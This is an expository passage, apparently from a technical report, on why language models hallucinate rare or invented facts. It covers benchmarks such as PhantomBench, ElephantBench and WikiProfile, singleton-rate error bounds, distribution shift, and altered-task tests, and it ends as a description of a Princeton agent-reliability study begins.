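### Terms that do not exist

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench to test language models on invented concepts. They took real terms from medicine, science and law, split some of the words at common prefixes and suffixes, and joined the pieces into new words. They then replaced half the words of a real term with these new words or with words from other terms, producing phrases such as "hemophilia lymphoma". For names of events, places and works, they joined a frequent phrase such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner".

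This gave 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched the Dolma corpus for each one, using four kinds of capitalisation, and found 28% of them, so random recombination alone would not have reliably produced terms that did not exist. They discarded these and thinned out overused name patterns, which left 62,411 candidates (36,901 terms and 25,510 names).

The study tested 23 models, six on the whole collection and the others on subsets of about 700 to 1,200 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the 23, judged whether each response abstained. The table gives the share of responses that treated an invented term as real.

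| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (low effort) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

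Gemini 3.6 Flash usually recognised that a term was invented when asked directly whether it existed, but explained its meaning in 42% of cases when the question assumed it existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning also leave more room for a plausible answer than questions about a date or place. Another reason may be that some of the invented terms have an obvious literal meaning. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" would naturally mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. The benchmark counts a confident explanation like this as a hallucination, even though it might not mislead anyone.

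Larger models did not consistently have lower error rates. In the Qwen 3 family, the error rate on the meaning of invented terms fell from 23% with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 8% with 14 billion, then rose to 14% with 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was about twice as likely as the 8-billion one to explain an invented term. Jackson and colleagues similarly found that larger models were more accurate on real facts but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates.

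Models that write out their reasoning often did badly too. DeepSeek-R1 32B explained 67% of the invented terms. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low effort, with rates of 41% for meaning and 44% for place. But at medium effort it finished only 80% of its responses about meaning and 25% of those about place before reaching the length limit. Jung and Gonen calculated the rates from finished responses only, so the unfinished ones might have changed the result.

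Training a model further on medical or legal text had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral did worse than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM (90% against 64%). So a specialised model may be more dangerous in its own field than the model it was built from.

A response can abstain and still contain errors, and a program that counts abstentions would record it as safe. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that abstained and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. They checked these claims and found false or invented information in 11 of the responses. That is 17% of the 64, but the sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%.

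Models can also switch subjects without telling the user. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", one model described the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. A doctor who misremembered a term might not notice that the answer was about something else.

Invented terms can partly stand in for rare ones when measuring abstention. Abstention on invented concepts accounts for about 60% of the variation in abstention on rare concepts and about 10% on common ones (the squares of the correlations given earlier, 0.78 and 0.31). Models also declined in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or assuming a typing error. For the typical model, changing the type of 9% of the abstentions would make the mix for invented concepts match the mix for rare ones, compared with 43% to match the mix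 for common ones.

Abstention rates give only an upper limit on the error rate, however. If a model answers 40% of questions about real rare terms, it could be wrong on 0% to 40% of the questions. Two people also rated the invented names as less specific than rare real names (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). PhantomBench is therefore better suited to comparing how readily models make things up than to predicting an error rate. It also does not cover the newest models, such as Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

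### Accuracy and frequency

Two early studies found that language models are more accurate on real facts that are more common. Kandpal and colleagues measured how common a fact is by counting documents, while Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to build the question set PopQA. Later work has confirmed the pattern repeatedly, and Jung and Gonen call it well established.

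Newer benchmarks try to account for frequency when they score a model. *KGHaluBench* draws random subjects from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The difficulty of each question is

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(Q - P)}}$$

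where *Q* is the average complexity of the three facts, *P* is the popularity of the subject on a scale from 0 to 1, and *α* sets how sharply difficulty changes. If *Q* equals *P*, the difficulty is 0.5, and a less popular subject raises it. The popularity estimate combines page views, the length of the subject's Wikipedia article and five other statistics. Scaling accuracy by difficulty means that a model does not lose out because its random questions happened to be obscure.

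However, the difficulty estimate partly measures difficulty for models rather than rarity, because the researchers based some of its weights on how well models had scored on each type of subject and fact. The automatic grading is also imperfect. Its check of whether a response describes the right subject agreed with human judgement 79% of the time, and its check of individual facts, which counts a missing fact as incorrect, agreed 88% of the time. A difference of a few points between two models on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one is more reliable.

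ElephantBench tests whether models' answers reflect disagreement between sources. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for pairs of pages with conflicting accounts of the same fact among web pages that a quality filter would normally remove from training data. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and others give 27 August. They kept a question only if authoritative sources independent of the original pages supported each account and human reviewers approved the question, which left 1,094 of 8,254 candidates.

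The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both conflicting accounts for 52.4% of the questions, only one for 45.3%, and a wrong answer or neither account for the remaining 2.4%. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave a wrong answer or neither account for 81% of the questions, compared with 8.5% for a version with 397 billion parameters. But the larger version gave only one account for 59% of the questions, compared with 17% for the small one. For a task where the disagreement matters, such as establishing a disputed date in a legal case, an answer with one account could mislead even though a source supports it.

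The best models' failure rates of 2% to 3% are weak evidence that models have mastered rare facts. These rates are far lower than the 12% error rate on AA-Omniscience, but the questions behind them are easier. Either account counts as a correct recall. The filter also selects pages by quality rather than by how rare their contents are, and Mother Teresa's birthday, for example, is not an obscure fact.

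The study provides newer evidence on frequency. Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their collection that supported each account. When the more common account had one standard deviation more support, the failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower. When the less common account had one standard deviation more support, the share of responses that gave both accounts was about 15 points higher. These are associations, and the page counts only approximate each model's training data. On average, models gave both accounts for 39% of questions about people, organisations and events, but for only 6% of those about consumer products and services.

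### Building a test for one's own field

Because error rates vary this much with the field and the choice of questions, an operator needs a test built from the service's own work. The best starting point is a random sample of real questions, grouped by how often their subjects appear in a public corpus or in the field's literature. Experts can then write the answers from authoritative documents and note where sources disagree. The pipeline behind ElephantBench can help find such disagreements in a collection of documents.

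The tester should keep the questions that models usually answer correctly. If the invented service's model gets 20% of rare questions wrong and the tester discards half of the set, removing only questions the model answered correctly, the measured error rate doubles to 40%. The harder set may be useful for ranking models, but its error rate is a poor estimate of how often the service gets rare questions wrong.

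A second set can consist of invented terms, made by recombining real names from the field, such as those of drugs, statutes, medical codes or software packages. Experts should remove any terms that exist or have an obvious literal meaning. The tester should phrase each question as if the term were real, as a mistaken user would. By the rule from the previous section, 300 such questions with no invented answers would support a rate below 1%. The tester should also mix in real rare terms, because otherwise a model that declines every question would pass.

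The test should run on the complete service, with its actual instructions and any search tools, and should record right, partly right, wrong and declined answers separately. If another model grades the answers, its mistakes can outnumber the service's when the error rate is low. A grader that marks 5% of right answers as wrong would make a true error rate of 1% look like about 6%. Experts can correct this by reviewing every answer marked wrong and a sample of those marked right or declined. The operator should also keep most of the questions private, because developers could otherwise train on them and make the scores meaningless. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of their original set for this reason.

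## Why rare facts produce errors

A model can get a rare fact wrong because the fact never appeared in its training data, or because the model stored the fact but fails to recall it. For absent facts, a statistical estimate from the 1950s implies a minimum error rate for base models. Recall failures need a separate explanation and different remedies.

### Estimating what the training data lacks

Suppose a small collection of texts contains ten mentions of birthdays. Four are of Albert Einstein's, three are of Marie Curie's, and the other three are of three different people's, each mentioned once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of mentions that concern people named only once to estimate the share of future mentions that will concern new people. Here that share is 3 in 10, so about 30% of future birthday mentions should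 concern people whose birthdays are not yet in the collection.

To see why, we can remove one of the ten mentions at random and treat it as a new arrival. The person it names is missing from the other nine only if the mention was one of the three one-offs, which happens 30% of the time. Ten mentions are too few for a precise estimate. With a million, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true share at least 99% of the time, according to a bound that Kalai and colleagues use in their proofs.

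*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies this estimate to language models. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. In the small collection, three of the five people appear only once. They account for three of the ten examples, so the singleton rate is 30%.

A model may well memorise the three singletons, but their number still indicates how often new text will mention people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

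Even a collection as large as the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant share of the items often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate passages from training data, and most of the details in the minutes of a town meeting appear nowhere else.

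### Producing statements and judging them

A model that has never seen someone's birthday could avoid an error by not stating one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why base models still make such errors. They compare producing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. Half of the statements in the judging test are valid, drawn as often as they occur in real text. The other half are errors, drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can be used to judge the statements, because it assigns a probability to each one. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. The share of statements that this rule misjudges is err_iiv,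 where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

The model's own error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it produces is false. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, *δ*, is a weak measure of miscalibration. For statements with a probability above 1/|*E*|, it is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of real text.

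The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes true and false statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. If the rule accepts a false statement, the model produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

The rule can also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If *δ* is zero, statements with a probability of 1/|*E*| or less must also make up 20% of the model's output. True statements can account for very little of this, since at most |*V*| of these statements are true and their combined probability is at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest of the 20% must be errors.

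An example with 1,000 people shows how close the bound can be. Suppose texts mention their birthdays equally often, but the training data contains the birthdays of only 800 and just the names of the other 200. A calibrated model states each of the 800 known birthdays with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% of its output evenly over the 365 possible birthdays of each of the other 200 people, so each of these statements has a probability of 1 in 365,000.

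There are 364 wrong dates per person, or 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. The rule accepts the 800 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including the true birthdays of the 200 unknown people. Those make up 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 10%, and the bound is

$$2 \times 10\% - \frac{1{,}000}{364{,}000} - 0 \approx 19.7\%$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or about 19.9%, because one guess in 365 happens to be right.

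### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model could make fewer errors by devoting more of its output to people it has data on, though pretraining discourages this shift. If statements about the 800 known birthdays made up 90% of its output instead of 80%, its error rate would fall to about 10%. The bound would fall too, because *δ* would rise from 0 to 10 percentage points.

In pretraining, developers minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln *p̂*(*x*) over real text, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to text *x*. Let *A* be the set of statements above the threshold, *p̂*(*A*) their share of the model's output and *p*(*A*) their share of real text. Now multiply the probability of every statement in *A* by a factor *s*, and rescale all probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The loss becomes

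$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - \hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

and its slope at *s* = 1 is

$$L'(1) = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

The size of this slope is *δ*. If *δ* is not zero, changing *s* slightly in one direction would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. In the example, the model that puts 90% of its output on known birthdays has a higher loss than the calibrated one, because 20% of real birthday mentions are about the other 200 people.

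The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment. OpenAI's measurements offer some support, as the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training made its calibration worse. However, Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on multiple-choice answers differs from calibration over the statements a model generates.

### The singleton bound

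The judging test and the Good-Turing estimate together give a minimum error rate for *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern that would let anyone work them out. Kalai and colleagues model such facts as questions whose right answers are independent random draws, like birthdays. Real text contains either the right answer or "I don't know". For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

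$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The terms are:

- err, the share of the base model's responses that are wrong when questions come up as often as in the training data;
- sr, the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*;
- |*E_c*|, the number of wrong answers to question *c*, taken for the question that has the fewest;
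- *N*, the number of training examples;
- *δ*, the miscalibration described above.

The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with √*N* allows for chance variation in the training data.

For birthdays in a fixed format, |*E_c*| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a million training examples and no miscalibration, the bound is

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^6}{1{,}000} \approx 0.200 - 0.005 - 0.118 = 0.077$$

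or 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate. They construct one that memorises every answer in its training data and picks at random when it has seen none. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

| Training examples | No calibrated model can do better than | The memorising model does no worse than |
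|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Both limits approach the singleton rate as the amount of data grows. With only 100,000 examples, the lower limit is negative and therefore useless. It is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer. Real models' error rates can exceed the upper limit because the models do not memorise their training data perfectly.

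The 20% here is a share of training examples. It is unrelated to the invented service's 20% error rate on rare questions, which depends on what users ask and how developers trained the model after pretraining.

### When the bound does not apply

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text because people rarely write that way. Although the title of their earlier paper contains the words "must hallucinate", they therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models.

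Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem. A calibrated base model learns how often writers admit ignorance about a subject, which has little to do with whether its own training data contains the answer. Post-training can teach it to abstain when it lacks the answer, but grading that gives no credit for abstention rewards guessing.

*Innovation (2026)*, a theoretical analysis of hallucination, gives a bound that applies whether or not a model is calibrated. If true statements are sparse and nothing distinguishes them from false ones, almost every statement a model produces that it did not see in training is false. The model can then avoid errors only by repeating what it has seen or by abstaining.

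The bound means little for the many facts that follow a pattern. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. The bound also means little for country capitals, which appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero.

Other facts follow a pattern only in part. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) extends the theory to scientific hypotheses, where known results make some unseen statements more plausible than others. If each plausible hypothesis has a 20% to 50% chance of being true, a model that produces such hypotheses should make one to four false statements for every true one.

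To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two families on data with different singleton rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Models trained on data with higher singleton rates produced more of the correct answers in test sets newer than the models' knowledge. This is useful in research, where someone can test each proposal, but a user who cannot test them has no way to tell correct guesses from errors.

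The bound also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training data mentions it. In the example with 1,000 people, if users asked only about the 200 unknown birthdays, a model that never abstained would get 99.7% of the answers wrong. If half of the questions were about those 200, the error rate would be about 50%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and expect higher error rates without it.

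The proofs also assume that the training data contains no errors, whereas real data contains many that a model can repeat.

### Experiments with singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between singletons and hallucination by building small models whose training data they controlled. They took 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each fact was repeated, drew 5,000 training examples and had each model generate 5,000 statements. They counted any statement that did not match one of the 20,000 facts as a hallucination.

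When a few facts were very common and most were rare, as in much real text, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 45% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%. A hallucination rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and these models were less well calibrated when the singleton rate was high. When most facts had similar frequencies, the singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90%, and Miao and Kearns found no clear link with hallucination.

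These were *bigram* models, which predict each item from only the one before it. A bigram model can easily give a film the wrong year, because it predicts the year from the genre alone. Some of its hallucinations therefore come from its simplicity rather than from missing facts. Miao and Kearns report that models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less, but that the link with singletons remained.

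Researchers also tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination. After training a model, they counted some of its training examples a second time, which made the model more likely to repeat them. They calculated the singleton rate from the original data, so it stayed the same. Double-counting 312 of the 5,000 examples sharply increased miscalibration. As they double-counted more examples, hallucination fell by up to 50%, with the largest reductions where the singleton rate was high. Double-counting all 5,000 undid the effect, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

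Miao and Kearns suggest that developers should reconsider how thoroughly they remove duplicates from training data. But their models generated statements without being asked a question, so they could hallucinate less by producing more of the statements they had seen in training. When a user asks for the birthday of someone who was not in the training data, the model has to guess or abstain, and repeating other people's birthdays does not help it answer.

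Miao and Kearns also gave Google's Gemini prompts with more than 1,000 invented sentences and had it generate more. Hallucination again rose with the singleton rate when the frequencies were uneven. This experiment tests how a large model continues a list in its prompt, which may differ from how it recalls its training data.

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran experiments closer to ordinary training. They found that the link between singletons and true discoveries weakened when repeated training on the same data made a model less calibrated. This agrees with the theory, in which both true and false novelties depend on calibration.

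### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model can give the same wrong answer whether it never stored a fact or stored it but can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

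Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text of an article up to the point where the answer appears. The model then either continued the text or answered a question about what comes next. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the graded responses to either task were correct, and they excluded answers that a model could easily guess from the preceding text.

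The test of whether a model can recall the fact consists of four questions, asked without the article. Two follow the order in which the article states the fact, such as where Oasis played its first show. The other two reverse it, such as which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. To pass, a model must get more than half of its graded responses right on each question. Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without.

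The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those it had apparently not stored.

These failure rates are not error rates for ordinary questions, because a model fails the recall test even if it answers three of the four questions correctly every time. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on just one of two tasks, and this looser standard makes the gap between storage and recall look larger. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the article's order, but 74% when they reversed it.

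The comparison between rare and popular facts is more informative, because both groups face the same rules. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of the pages with facts from the most-read fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| | Least-read pages | Most-read pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 points |
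| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Of every 100 facts from the least-read pages, Gemini had stored about 94 or 95. It could recall 60 directly and another 19 with reasoning. It could not recall about 16 stored facts even with reasoning, and it had not stored the other 5 or 6.

Small models store far fewer facts than large ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. In the larger models, more of the failures involved facts the model had stored. An operator who chooses a small model to save money can therefore expect missing facts to cause a larger share of the errors.

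Models could also pick out answers that they could not produce. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models chose from four possible answers. Reasoning may help in a similar way, by bringing up related details that lead to the answer. Reasoning also made the models' answers more consistent, so the gains did not come just from more varied guesses.

### How the two explanations fit together

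Facts in Wikipedia are rarely singletons, because other websites copy its articles and most of the facts in them come from sources published elsewhere. The singleton bound for such facts is therefore close to zero, and a model that memorised all its training data would get nearly all of them right. The errors on WikiProfile must have another cause, and Calderon and colleagues propose failed recall.

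Kalai and Vempala had already noted that models often invent references, even though few references should appear only once in the training data, since authors list their books and articles on websites, in CVs and in indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, and note that a database built from the same data would be more reliable. Given the WikiProfile results, a model may also have stored a title but be unable to retrieve it from the question.

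WikiProfile provides little evidence about facts such as birthdays in obituaries or decisions in local meeting minutes. Even its least-read pages describe subjects that someone considered worth an encyclopedia article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent and that the results may not carry over to other text.

The results change how to interpret the earlier finding by Kandpal, Mallen and their colleagues that accuracy falls as facts become rarer. For the strongest models and facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, most of the decline comes from failure to recall facts the model has stored. For facts that few or no documents contain, the main cause is that the model lacks the information.

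Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the model has never seen. The system needs a document that contains the birthday, or it should abstain. If the model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it, an operator can turn on reasoning or give the model a list of possible answers. Developers can also train models to make better use of what they have stored. A document also helps with stored facts, because the model does not have to recall the answer.

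An operator can use the WikiProfile method to find which kind of failure is more common in a particular field. The operator takes questions that the model got wrong and gives it the text that precedes each answer in a source document. If the model completes the text correctly, it has probably stored the fact. The operator should leave out questions whose answers an expert could guess from the preceding text. Running all of WikiProfile on a leading model costs about $500, so most services should be able to afford a smaller test.

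In the invented service, the model gets 10 of the 50 rare questions wrong each day. Suppose it currently answers without reasoning, and that reasoning would help as much as it did on WikiProfile. If all ten errors concern facts the model has stored, reasoning would leave 3.5 to 6 errors a day. If all ten concern facts it hasn't stored, 8 to 9.5 would remain. Even 3.5 errors a day is 35 times the service's limit of 0.1.

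## Errors on unfamiliar tasks and wordings

Models also make errors on inputs that require no rare fact, such as an arithmetic problem with unusual rules or an ordinary request worded unusually. Kalai and colleagues describe two statistical causes, a model that fits the task poorly and inputs that differ too much from the training data.

### Models that fit the task poorly

Most language models of the 1980s and 1990s were *trigram* models, which predict each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider two prompts for such a model, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both times the model sees only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability, *q*. If the two prompts are equally common and the model always chooses one of these endings, its error rate is

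$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

More training data cannot lower this rate. A model that used more of the preceding words could lower it, but the data needed to count word sequences grows exponentially with their length.

The general result uses the judging test from the previous section. Let opt be the lowest share of statements that any model of a given type could misjudge. If every question has exactly one right answer and at least *C* possible answers, then

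$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

In the example, *C* is 2. A trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, although it is correct after only one. Any single label for "her mind", correct or incorrect, is therefore wrong for one of the two prompts, and the same is true of "his mind". So opt is 1/2, and the bound is again 1/2.

Some tasks suit language models badly. Counting letters is one, because models receive text as *tokens*, which are often chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's models receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K, so they do not receive each letter separately. This helps explain why DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the letters. DeepSeek-R1 avoids the error by spelling the word out before it counts. An operator can often solve this kind of problem by choosing a reasoning model or by giving the model a suitable tool, such as a program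 that counts letters.

### When use differs from training

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the inputs it receives in use. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question may be rare in training data, and some models get it wrong.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived the standard bound on errors under distribution shift. It applies to a classifier *h*, a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. As *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes it out, the bound is

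$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \beta$$

Here *ε_S*(*h*) is the error rate of classifier *h* on the source distribution *S*, which supplied the training data, and *ε_T*(*h*) is its error rate on the target distribution *T*, where people use it. The divergence *d*(*S*, *T*) measures how much the two distributions differ. Two classifiers of the same type as *h* may disagree more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other, and *d* is twice the largest difference in disagreement rate for any such pair. The joint error *β* is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that a single classifier can achieve.

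To prove the bound, let *h\** be the classifier that achieves *β*. When *h* gets a target input wrong, either *h\** is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most the target error of *h\** plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most half of *d*. On source inputs, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source error rates. The source and target error rates of *h\** sum to *β*, so combining these inequalities gives the bound.

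Suppose a spam filter gets 1% of its usual emails wrong, half of *d* is 6 percentage points and *β* is 2%. The filter then gets at most 9% of the new emails wrong. If new customers of the invented service worded 100 of the 950 common questions unusually, and the model's error rate on those 100 rose from 1% to 9%, the service would make 27.5 errors a day instead of 19.5.

The joint error, *β*, can be large even when the inputs look the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a word that once expressed disapproval and then became slang for approval. A classifier that judges the old texts correctly will misjudge the new ones. When *β* is large, no classifier does well on both distributions, so training on source data alone will not produce a good classifier for the target, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

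This bound is very hard to calculate for a language model. Estimating *d* requires samples from the source distribution, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that the mixture of training data is usually opaque. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, adds that training in several phases makes it unclear what the source distribution is. It could be the pretraining text, the later examples of good answers or some mixture of the two.

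The flexibility of large models is another obstacle. If two classifiers of the same type can agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, half of *d* is 100 percentage points and the bound allows any error rate on the target inputs. Estimating *β* also requires correct answers for the target inputs, and a tester who has those can measure the model's error rate directly. In a conversation, the target distribution is not fixed, because what users write next depends on the model's last reply.

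An operator can therefore use the theory mainly to decide which changes to look for. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that language models tolerate mild shifts fairly well, but their performance can drop abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to specialised jargon. Hidden assumptions can also fail, as when models in security tests mistook real systems for simulated ones.

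### Tests with altered tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, even though the decoding procedure was the same. They also found that models do better on more probable inputs and on more common versions of a task.

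*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used this link to predict errors before a model answers. The paper calculated the *surprisal* of each token in a sentence, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. A small classifier used this and related measures to predict which idioms and metaphors a model would misread. It did better than classifiers that used only average probabilities, which missed every error of several models on the hardest tests. The improvement was clearest for small models. The method needs token probabilities, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the interfaces of leading commercial models do not provide them.

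In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10, but 100 in base 9, where 10 comes right after 8. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and did much worse in base 9. Evidently, some of the procedures it had learned were tied to their usual setting.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates so that they could vary the names and numbers. Accuracy usually fell when they changed the numbers, and fell much further when they added an irrelevant clause. In one problem, the model had to work out how many kiwis someone picked over three days, and the added clause said that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The added clauses lowered accuracy by more than 65 percentage points for the small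 model Phi-3-mini and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

A model that writes out its reasoning steps can still fail at a new task. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step. The models solved nearly every problem of the kinds in their training data and almost none that required a new combination of transformations. A little training on the new kind of problem restored their accuracy. Results from tiny models trained only on letter puzzles are weak evidence about large models trained on much of the web.

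Later models do far better on most such tests. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that o1 performed much better than GPT-4 at decoding messages, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable ones. *VeRA* showed that changing the numbers in school mathematics problems has largely stopped causing errors.

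ARC-AGI-3 is a more demanding test of unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released it in March as a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of the games, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 70.3% does not mean the model failed 30% of the games.

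The jump from under 1% to 100% in eight months means older failures on unfamiliar tasks are a poor guide to current models. The difference of almost 30 points between the two set-ups matters just as much to an operator, because a high score with one set-up may not carry over to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, and warns that models and developers may specialise in whatever is scored. An operator should therefore test a model with the instructions, tools and interface it will have in use.

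### The Princeton study of agents

An agent must complete many steps, often with tools that fail or change. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test how 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, performed under these conditions. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

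Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero for models that allow it. They then changed one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o reworded each task in five ways, imitating real users with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
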